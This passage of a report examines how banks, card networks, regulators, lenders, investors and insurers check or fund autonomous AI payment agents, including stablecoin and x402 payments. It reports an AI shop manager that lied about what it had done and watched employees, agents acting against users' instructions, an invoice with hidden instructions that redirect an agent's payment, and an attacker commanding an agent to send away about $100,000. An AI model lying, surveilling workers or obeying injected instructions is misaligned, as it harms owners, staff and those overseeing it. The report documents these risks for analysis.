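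Two of the Hong Kong projects deal directly with agents' payments. The payments arm of HKT (2026), a telecommunications company, will develop an "Agentic ID" that binds each agent to a verified person or company. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the underlying data, so an agent could show that its owner had passed an identity check without giving the owner's name. Like a bank's identity check, this design would exclude an agent with no owner but admit a reckless one whose owner is verified. Visa (2026) is working with Bank of China (Hong Kong) to connect the bank's agent to a restaurant platform and a mobile operator, and purchases would require the customer's consent.

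A pilot by Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, has gone further, because it handles real invoices. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) reported on 20 October that when an agent starts to pay an approved invoice, Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment. No person has to authenticate at that moment. FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (2026) reports that the agent uses a token instead of a shared login, and that the firms are already processing transactions from end to end. These checks should stop an impostor from paying with the buyer's credentials, but they are less useful against a false invoice that someone in the buyer's company has already approved.

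J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, tested a stricter arrangement with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent had to keep enough euros in an account in Frankfurt, and could request currency trades to do so. Kinexys first verified the agent's identity and authority, then compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's own agent could then execute the trade, deny it or pass it to a person. *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증* (홍, 2026) reports that the test was a simulation between fictional overseas companies and that Hyundai Card announced its success on 27 November.

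Of these trials, only the Kinexys test compared each request with a signed mandate and had a defined route to a human reviewer. The test succeeded in the sense that the system worked from start to finish, but neither Daly nor 홍 reports how many improper requests it caught or how many proper ones it refused. Those figures would matter most to a bank deciding whether to rely on the system. Brodsky expects that, until payment systems widely adopt such checks, agent payments will remain limited to cases that a person has approved beforehand.

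Even if a bank correctly identifies an agent it has dealt with a hundred times, it cannot be sure what the agent will do next. Identity checks do not have this limit with most other payment software. The International Monetary Fund, in a note that Gordon cites, observed that an agent may answer the same prompt in different ways, whereas payment systems depend on predictable rules.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

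How strict a bank is with agents depends heavily on whether it has to refund their mistakes. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (for debit cards and transfers from consumers' accounts) and the Truth in Lending Act (for credit cards) limit what a customer loses to an unauthorised payment, often to $50 if the customer reports it quickly. Broadly, a payment is unauthorised if someone else made it without authority and the customer did not benefit from it.

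Neither definition fits the egg purchase well. Fowler had given the agent access to his account, and he received the eggs. The rule for debit cards and transfers particularly disadvantages people who share their logins. If a customer gives someone a means of access to an account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised, even if they exceed the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Congress wrote this rule for people, and it is unclear how far it applies to software. Lawyers expect agents' payments to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

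British law leaves a similar gap. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2 December 2026) illustrates it with a hypothetical case. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. The business could say it never authorised the payment, but customers can consent to payments in advance, and the bank could argue that the business did so when it set up the agent.

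The business could instead claim under the rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into transferring money. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse many victims. But the rules refer to deceiving the consumer, and it is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts. The business could therefore lose under both sets of rules, because the payment was authorised but the fraudster deceived software rather than a person.

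A precise mandate would help in this case. If the business had authorized the agent to pay only existing suppliers using verified bank details, the transfer would clearly fall outside that authority. If the agent had general authority to settle invoices, the bank would have a stronger argument. A record of what the agent was authorized to do may therefore matter as much in a later dispute as when the payment is made.

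Whether a bank profits from agents' purchases depends partly on who bears the losses. Suppose a bank earns $1.50 on each $100 card purchase and must refund the full $100 whenever an agent buys something wrongly. It breaks even if 1.5% of agents' purchases are wrongful. If customers bear 90% of each loss, it breaks even at 15%. If agents got 5% of purchases wrong, the bank would lose money if it bore the full losses but make money if customers bore 90% of them.

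US banks are moving towards the second arrangement. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports warnings from several of them. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November 2026, treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The terms cover online, mobile and business banking, with about 70 million digital customers, and make customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) notes that several large banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

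Consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so even with such a clause, Wells Fargo would have to refund a consumer's payment that the Act treats as unauthorised. But the Act does not protect business accounts, so the kitchen shop's company would depend much more on its contract with the bank.

A reasonable argument for making customers bear the losses is that they choose the agent, write its instructions and can switch it off, so they should have a reason to watch it. But a bank can notice when agents in a hundred accounts start paying the same new recipient, which a customer who sees only one account cannot. If customers bear all the losses, the bank has less reason to look for such patterns, though it still has legal duties and a reputation to protect.

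Banks that expect to bear losses have often blocked agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them, joining banks that had already restricted outside agents. Some agents log in with a customer's own password and permission. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart, and to tell whether a user has authorised an agent or the agent has gone rogue. Some banks have also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Without reliable know-your-agent checks to tell good agents from bad ones, a bank has to either refuse them all or make someone else pay for the losses the bad ones cause.

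### Regulators ask for proof of authority

Regulators have identified the same problem but have not yet settled who should bear the loss. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised two issues: how institutions stay accountable for the agents they deploy, and how they can tell whether a customer's agent is authorized to move money or make financial decisions.

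Later that month, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published guidance for firms that plan to offer agents in financial services. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that don't just provide information but start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need the regulator's authorisation. That authorisation licenses the firm but doesn't establish whether a customer authorised a particular payment. A week later, RUSI still treated the question of the manipulated invoice as open.

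*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 7 December 2026) said that regulators were reportedly examining whether banks are unfairly trying to use new terms to hold customers liable for what agents do. If regulators limit these terms, banks will have more reason to check agents carefully, but also more reason to block them until good checks exist.

### Fees, disputes and harm to other people

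Card networks, processors and issuing banks earn money when people and agents buy things. Stripe's standard US price for an online card payment has been 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $3.20 on a $100 sale, and Stripe pays the bank and the network out of that fee. Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, told Fortune that he did not expect payments by machines to be a huge source of revenue in the next year, but thought they would become a meaningful new market within five years. A network that declines too many legitimate purchases by agents risks losing that business to a competitor or to stablecoins.

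Payment firms also lose money and trust if agents cause a wave of fraud. In September 2026 a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*). Payment firms therefore have good reason to remove agents that steal from customers or cheat merchants. Those are the cases in which someone complains and a payment firm may have to cover the loss.

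Other harm may never lead to a complaint. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent spends $200 on 100 fake reviews. The seller delivers them, the shop's sales rise, and the owner has no reason to dispute the charge. The reviews harm shoppers who trust them and competitors who lose sales, but none of these people is a party to the payment. The processor or network may forbid such sellers and can cut one off if it finds out, but it probably couldn't tell from the card data alone what the agent had bought.

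Visa's *AI agents and security* similarly emphasises that an agent's behaviour must match the buyer's intent. The agent should not bypass negotiated terms with suppliers, miss discounts or choose slower or riskier ways to pay. These demands are sensible for the buyer, but an agent could meet all of them while buying fake reviews, if that is what the buyer wants.

Know-your-agent credentials could still make payment firms more responsive to how agents behave, because they let a firm keep a record of disputes for each agent. How well this works depends on what a credential covers. If one credential covers every agent from a large provider, a single shop's reckless agent will hardly affect the provider's average dispute rate. If each agent has its own credential, linked to its owner, a network could cancel that credential, and the agent could no longer use it at any merchant that accepts the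 scheme.

For now, an agent that loses its credential can often use its owner's ordinary card number instead, or a shopping account with a saved card, like the one Operator used to buy the eggs. Cancelling a credential will stop few determined owners unless merchants and banks also refuse agents without one. To do that, they would have to recognise agents posing as people, which banks say is difficult.

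## Do lenders and investors hold autonomous agents back or push them forward?

Lenders and investors have so far mostly pushed autonomous agents forward. A card network looks at one payment at a time, but a lender or investor commits money for months or years. That gives them more reason to ask how a business operates and more power to change it, but they use that power mainly to protect their return. Investors have put more than $250 million into four firms that supply, secure or insure AI agents, and the company behind the best-known agent-run shops has kept them open even though they lose money.

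### Why a lender watches its borrower

*Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explained banks as a cheap way to watch borrowers on behalf of many savers. Diamond's *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996) sets out the argument in a small example.

A business needs $1 million, and 10,000 savers have $100 each. The project has an 80% chance of bringing in $1.4 million and a 20% chance of bringing in $1 million, but only the owner will see which happens. The savers want an average return of 5%, or $1.05 million in total. If they agree to take a share of the profits, the owner will report that there are none. They therefore set a fixed repayment and threaten to close the business if the owner pays less. In this example, closure leaves nothing for anyone. Because the savers get their money only when the project goes well, they must ask for $1.3125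 million ($1.05 million divided by 0.8), which is 31.25% interest.

Someone who could check the takings would do better, because they could accept $1 million when that is all there is and insist on full payment otherwise. This would save a $1 million business from closure a fifth of the time, which is worth $200,000 on average. Each check costs $200. If every saver checked, they would spend $2 million in total, but a bank can check once for all of them.

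The savers cannot see whether the bank checks, so the bank promises them a fixed amount and fails if it doesn't pay. A bank with one loan would fail whenever its borrower did badly, and the savers would have gained nothing. If a bank makes two independent loans, both go badly only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and a bank that checks can survive one bad loan. Diamond calculates that this bank can lend at 18.875% and still find checking worthwhile. With more loans, the rate falls further.

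The bank in this example checks only how much money the borrower has. That might be unusually easy to check for a shop run by an agent, because nearly all its sales pass through accounts that a lender's software can read.

The argument also depends on loans failing independently, and Diamond notes that in practice defaults tend to happen together. Suppose both borrowers use the same AI model, and a faulty update ruins both shops at once. If they always fail together, the chance of two bad loans rises from 4% to 20%, and the bank is no safer than if it had made one loan. A bank with many agent-run borrowers would therefore have a financial reason to ask which model each of them uses, which banks do not usually ask when they open an account. But the bank would be looking for faults that cause many defaults, so a model that made steady profits by deceiving people would pass its check.

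### Why a lender refuses instead of charging more

A lender worried about an agent may refuse the loan rather than charge a higher rate. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed that lenders may do this because higher rates drive away borrowers with safe plans and push those who remain towards riskier ones.

Suppose ten shops each want to borrow $20,000 to buy stock, and the lender needs to get back $21,000 per loan on average. Eight of the shops will sell their stock for $24,500. The other two each have a 60% chance of selling theirs for $32,000 and will otherwise get nothing. The lender can't tell which shops are which. If it asks for $24,000, all ten apply and it gets back $22,080 per loan on average. If it asks for $25,000, the eight safe shops drop out because they would lose money, and the average falls to $15,000. Even at $32,000,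 the most the risky shops could pay, the average is only $19,200. Of these three amounts, $24,000 is best for the lender, so if it has money for only six loans, it turns four shops away instead of raising the price.

In Stiglitz and Weiss's model, the lender turns down some borrowers who look exactly like those it accepts, so a refusal of this kind is not a judgement on the applicant. Agent-run companies have short records, so lenders may well refuse many of them, careful and reckless alike. The interest rate can also affect what an agent does after it gets the loan. An agent instructed to maximise its owner's profit may switch to a gamble if a safe plan would leave nothing after interest, since the lender bears most of the loss when the gamble fails.

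Stiglitz and Weiss mention another form of rationing, in which banks base later credit on the borrower's earlier performance. This comes closer to holding borrowers back, because they can lose credit by behaving badly, but the performance that counts is again repayment.

Owners who cannot borrow can also look for investors. *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995) reports other economists' finding that the rationing in the 1981 model disappears if entrepreneurs can sell shares instead of borrowing. Under different assumptions, investors ration their money too. If a bank refuses the kitchen shop's owner, the owner may therefore simply turn to someone more willing to take risks.

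### Why a firm with its own cash escapes

Funders have influence only while someone needs their money. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that managers who can pay for projects from the firm's own earnings avoid the scrutiny that comes with raising new capital. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Managers are tempted to spend this money on growth instead of returning it to shareholders, because a larger firm brings them more power and usually more pay.

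Jensen's main example was the oil industry after 1973. Higher prices brought in a lot of cash when the industry needed to shrink. The ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept spending heavily on exploration, although the average return was below the cost of capital, and bought retailing and office equipment businesses that mostly did badly. Jensen's remedy was for firms to borrow and hand the proceeds to their shareholders. A firm that does this must make regular repayments, and lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it stops.

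An agent has no salary to protect, but the kitchen shop's owner told its agent to grow the business, which could lead to similar overspending. A more serious problem is that funders can most easily restrain agents that are losing money or growing faster than their earnings allow. A highly capable agent that earns more than it spends could stop asking anyone for funds, and its owner might then be the only person who could refuse it anything.

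### What covenants, stages and board seats can do

A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement about how the borrower will behave. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can usually demand early repayment, even if every instalment was on time. The kitchen shop's lender could require the owner to approve any payment above $2,000, keep records of the agent's actions, and give notice before changing the model. According to Diamond's *Monitoring and Reputation* (1991), a bank that watches a borrower closely can use what it learns both to decide whether to lend and to set covenants. Buyers of debt sold on the open market rely on public information, such as the borrower's track record.

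Diamond's 1996 article adds that lenders enforce a covenant strictly when finding out why the borrower broke it would cost too much. Strict enforcement could suit agents well, because a lender can easily establish that an agent paid $5,000 without approval, even if the lender never understands why.

Investors in young companies often pay in stages. An investor might promise $250,000, hand over $50,000 now and hold back the rest until the agent's shop has 500 regular customers. At each stage, the investor can review months of evidence about the agent's behaviour and refuse to pay more. But an agent that needs 500 customers may attract them with ruinous discounts. The investor could instead require the agent to keep complaints or unauthorised payments below a set level.

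A board seat gives an investor access to internal information and a vote on budgets and on who manages the company. Lenders can also acquire such rights. Jensen describes financing arrangements in which each missed payment gives the funders new powers, such as a board seat, so that they can replace managers quickly.

Most of these tools need a person or a company to act on, as the table shows.

| Tool | Delegated agent | Agent-run company | Ownerless agent |
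|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant | Binds the principal, whom the lender can sue | Binds the company, and the owner too if the owner gave a guarantee | Nobody can sign it |
| Staged funding | Works if the principal needs the next payment | Works if the company needs the next payment | Works if the agent needs the next payment |
| Board seat | Works only if the principal is a company | Investors can vote to replace the agent or close the business | There is no board |
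| Loss of reputation | Falls on the principal | Falls on the owner, and perhaps the model's developer | A poor record may put off funders, but no person suffers |

Diamond compares a bankrupt owner's loss of reputation to past penalties such as debtors' prison. The threat of losing their reputation deters people because they expect to need credit or a job again. Dismissing an agent removes it from the business, but there is little reason to think the prospect deters it in the same way. The owner may also replace it with another copy of the same model, which will probably make the same mistakes. If an agent has no owner, withholding money is the only check that clearly still works, and only if the agent has no other source of money.

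### Shops run by agents and paid for by people

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, with a version of Claude as its manager. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that in the first phase, the agent ran the shop for about a month and lost money. *Safety Report August 2025*, from Andon Labs, found that none of Andon Labs' agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

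Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reported that newer models and better tools had largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic still didn't give the agent access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to put pressure on the first, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, which suggests that an investor who gave a board seat to software might get little oversight from it.

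The agents still made legal mistakes after their results improved. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Employees caught both mistakes, which a lender would not have found in the monthly accounts.

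Andon Market in San Francisco is a larger test. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop on a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, Luna had $60,000 left and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

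That is about $8,000 a month over five months. If the shop kept losing money at that rate, the rest would last another seven and a half months, well short of the end of the lease. (It might last longer, because part of the early spending probably went on setting up.)

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has similar problems. Its agent, Mona, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). In November, six months after setup costs had used up most of the café's budget, trade was still poor. The café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days the charges for using the AI model matched or exceeded its revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

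An ordinary lender would probably have called in its loan to either business because of the losses. At Andon Market, however, the conduct that deserves attention is how Luna behaved as manager. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop and watched employees. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence on the details. But lying and surveillance would be just as objectionable in a profitable shop, and closing every unprofitable shop would not prevent them.

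As the funder, Andon Labs can cancel the card, refuse more money or close the shops. Its role goes beyond funding, so it can also overrule the agents. Stan describes how a worker at Andon Market arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna issued warnings and arranged training. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. After Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable, Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company employs all the staff itself and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an agent's judgement alone.

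Andon Labs chose these protections as an employer and researcher. A lender with the same $100,000 at stake would have had them only if it had written them into the loan.

Unlike most funders, Andon Labs also has a reason to tolerate losses, because even a failing shop produces research and publicity. Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* how the experiment grew from vending machines into stores and cafés within a year. In September 2026, according to Slashdot, the company opened a waiting list for Pion, a product that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phones and banking.

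Andon Labs's investors are paying for more autonomy. *Andon Labs*, a page on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide a mirage. The company's stated alternative is to research ways of controlling agents and to test them in real businesses.

### Where investors have put their money

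Other investors have backed firms that help agents open accounts, make decisions and handle payments. Meow, which offers accounts for agents, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Tiger Global and Lux Capital, according to The Paypers. Meow issues corporate cards without a credit check, so there is one fewer point at which a lender might examine the business.

Taktile, which supplies banks with AI agents for regulated work, raised $110 million in a round led by Goldman Sachs Alternatives, according to PYMNTS's *This CEO Just Raised $110 Million to Make Banks Agent-First* (2026). Its chief executive expects bank customers to open accounts and apply for loans mainly by talking to an AI system. Taktile also promises its clients that they will keep regulatory oversight.

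Some of the money goes into controls on agents. Noma Security raised $100 million to keep companies' agents from being manipulated or exceeding their permissions, according to PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for agents, raised $15 million in 2025. Investors in these firms profit if businesses worry about agents, but they also need businesses to keep using them. Better controls make customers more willing to give agents authority, so this investment probably makes each agent safer while increasing the number in use.

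Four fundraisings are too few to show how the whole market behaves. Companies announce the money they raise but rarely mention the investors who turned them down, and investment contracts are usually private. So some investors may well have refused to fund an agent company on safety grounds, or demanded limits on what its product could do, without outsiders hearing about it. Meow's approval settings, for example, might reflect an investor's demand, a partner bank's rules or what customers wanted.

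Businesses that pay for their own agent projects abandon many of them. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The forecast combines these reasons, but only the last concerns safety. A company that cancels an agent because it costs too much has not necessarily learned whether the agent was safe, and may try again when prices fall.

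A 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. Companies named cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles. The survey covered AI projects of all kinds, many of which involved no agents. Privacy and security are safety concerns in a sense, but they are mainly risks to the company itself. The figures don't show how many companies stopped an agent because it might harm customers or strangers.

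### Investors in the AI developers

The companies that build the underlying models need far more money than any shop, which may put their investors in a better position to insist on safety. But in the best-known case, the conflict at OpenAI in November 2023, investors used their influence to reverse a decision by the people who formally controlled the company.

OpenAI's non-profit board, on which investors had no seats, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial interest in the outcome, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired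 him left the board.

The board had full legal authority over the company, but it could not enforce the dismissal once the company's main funder and most of its staff opposed the decision. A law firm's review later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal, but a board that did want to halt a dangerous project could face the same opposition.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gives a larger group of investors a say. Before listing in the United States, a company must file a document telling prospective shareholders about its business and risks. In an amended filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI development. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Cautious investors can treat the disclosure as a warning, but others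 may see it as a sign that the company is ahead of its competitors and buy more shares.

Eight days later, critics of Anthropic published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The organisers objected that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and that in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

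A statement like this could persuade some funds to stay away, but if enough other investors want the shares, the company will raise almost as much money without them. To change the company's conduct, many investors would have to refuse to buy, or some would have to acquire enough votes to influence the board. Those votes would help only if the holders cared more about safety than growth.

### Insurance as a condition of finance

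Harm to other people affects insurers more directly than lenders, because liability insurance covers successful claims against the customer. Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their coverage. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered clauses for general business liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An insurer that adopts such a clause no longer has a financial reason to find out whether a customer's agent is safe.

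AIUC takes the opposite approach. It combines a safety standard, independent audits and insurance, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). The auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and safer systems can get better terms. PYMNTS reports that businesses must show documented controls before they get cover. This comes closer than an ordinary loan to making finance depend on how the agent behaves, because an audit can find a fault before it costs anyone money.

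The approach works less well for harm that never leads to a claim. If the kitchen shop's agent buys fake reviews, each misled customer loses too little to sue over, and the insurer pays nothing. AIUC also wants to sell certificates, which could tempt it to make the audits easy to pass. That temptation is weaker if AIUC has to pay when agents it has certified fail. But AIUC works with partner insurers, and the more of the losses they cover, the less it has to lose from a lenient audit.

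Owners may not want this insurance. If the shop's company holds only $3,000 and limited liability protects the owner's savings, a policy that would pay $100,000 to injured customers mostly benefits the customers, while the shop pays the premium. A lender, landlord or large customer could require it, as mortgage lenders commonly require buildings insurance. The agent would then have to pass an audit before the owner could get the $20,000 loan, and the lender would not have to understand the agent.

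## Can an agent get by without banks and cards?

An AI agent can receive, hold and spend money without a bank account or a card if the people and programs it deals with accept cryptocurrency. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer keeps at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and that anyone can transfer on a blockchain. Banks, lenders and insurers have little control over an agent that pays this way. So far, agents mainly use stablecoins to buy data, computing power and the use of AI models, and the sums are small.

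### Wallets that need no application

A program can create and use a blockchain wallet without being asked for a name. It generates a long random number, called a private key, and calculates from it an address, which works roughly like an account number. Nobody can feasibly work out the key from the address, so the program can publish the address and keep the key secret. To pay someone, it writes an instruction to transfer tokens and signs it with the key. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money, and then record the transfer.

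In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects people to try out financial agents first in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain handle trading and lending. Gong's reason is that software can already take part in it, not that it is safer.

Many agents' wallets do have a company behind them. In a payment service that Amazon offers to developers, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase keeps the wallet's keys, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a repost of an article by employees of Amazon and the start-up t54. The agent can spend only during a session that has a spending limit and expires after 15 minutes to eight hours. Once it reaches the limit it has to stop, because it cannot open a new session itself. This works much like a prepaid card, and the companies involved can refuse to continue the service.

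If the agent's own software holds the key, no company has to agree to a payment. But the person who set up the wallet may have kept a copy of the key, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did. The owner of the server may also be able to read it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, by Marino and Juels, describes services that run agents inside protected hardware, which is meant to hide the agents' data even from whoever operates the machine. An agent run this way may hold a key that no person has.

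An agent with its own key can also lose its money quickly. Marino and Juels report that an attacker used commands to make an agent called AIxbt send away about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank might have questioned or recalled these payments, but a blockchain has no procedure for doing either.

### How an x402 payment works

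The most widely used way for agents to pay with stablecoins is x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers set aside in the 1990s for small online payments that never caught on. Suppose a data company sells a report on chopping board prices for five cents, and the kitchen shop's agent tries to buy it.

1. The agent requests the report from the company's server.
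2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer five cents in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A facilitator, a firm that handles x402 payments for sellers, checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
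6. The server delivers the report.

The agent needs no account with the seller, and no person has to approve the purchase. Stripe's standard fee for a five-cent card payment would be about 30 cents, six times the price of the report.

The buyer has less protection than with a card, because nobody can order a chargeback if the report is useless. The software also has faults. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' complaints about such systems, including cases in which a server delivered without being paid or rejected a valid payment.

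### How much agents actually buy

The totals that companies quote for x402 greatly overstate what agents buy. By September 2026, x402 had handled more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). But a simple script can make the same payments as an agent, and someone with two wallets can inflate the totals by sending the same dollar back and forth.

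In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced the money behind 136.7 million payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 activity. They grouped wallets funded from the same source and checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the group. They found that 21% of the payments certainly achieved nothing, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. These made up 54% of the total value. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, and only 15% went to someone outside. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, then all stopped within the same two seconds.

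Faking payments costs almost nothing because the facilitators pay the network fees, and it can be worthwhile because public rankings count payments. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, all of which the facilitators would pay.

Other researchers have removed suspicious payments in different ways. Hodge's *Who’s Actually Paying?* (2026) leaves out wallets that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses data from the analysis firm Artemis that exclude tests and wash trades (payments people make to themselves to inflate activity). Noah Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* applies an Artemis filter to a 30-day period for which people had been quoting $24 million.

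| Estimate | Recorded on blockchains | Left after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues: Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
| Hodge: three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa: May 2025 to April 2026 | Not given in the summary | $15.0 million |
| Levine: one 30-day period | $3 million | $1.6 million |

Even the screened totals include purchases by ordinary scripts and people. Hodge estimates that agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining purchases by value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. The estimate may be too low, because it assumes that a script runs any wallet that always pays the same price, and some agents buy a single service repeatedly. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent buyers to services listed in the main x402 catalogue.

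More recent activity is no larger. Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. They did not remove wash trades. Hodge estimates that agents move about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026.

### Twenty million payments that nobody approved

t54 sells software that rates how safe it is to pay a particular seller. The article that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted says that t54's system has processed over 20 million payments by agents, each between $0.001 and $0.01, without a person approving a single one. Together they were worth somewhere between $20,000 and $200,000.

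Reviewing each payment by hand would make no sense at this scale. If a person spent ten seconds on each, reviewing 20 million payments would take about 55,600 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work. At $20 an hour, each review would cost more than five cents for a payment of at most one cent. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* also notes that approving such a payment by hand can cost more than the payment.

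A person can still approve a budget. A limit of $5 covers 500 payments of one cent, and the agent can lose no more than $5 before someone has to act. Before each payment, t54's software scores the seller on payment history, website and reputation, and blocks the payment if the score is too low. The AI model cannot override this check. It protects the buyer from dishonest sellers but, like most card checks, does not cover what the purchase is for.

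It is also unclear how many of the 20 million payments were real purchases. Ling and colleagues traced 29.5 million payments in a group of wallets linked to t54 and another operator, and only 0.9% reached anyone outside the group. About 70% of the paying wallets made their first payment on the same day. A company that runs wallets for many customers could produce a similar pattern, and Ling and colleagues make no claim about t54's intentions or its business off the blockchain. The 20 million payments show that software can make payments at this scale without human approval, but not that agents bought 20 million things from independent sellers.

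### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer can stop an agent from moving its tokens even if the agent holds its own key. The token is a program on the blockchain, and the issuer can freeze any address by adding it to a list of addresses whose tokens the program will not move. BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, says that Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, can also unfreeze an address or permanently destroy the tokens there. Most of Tether's freezes follow a request from law enforcement.

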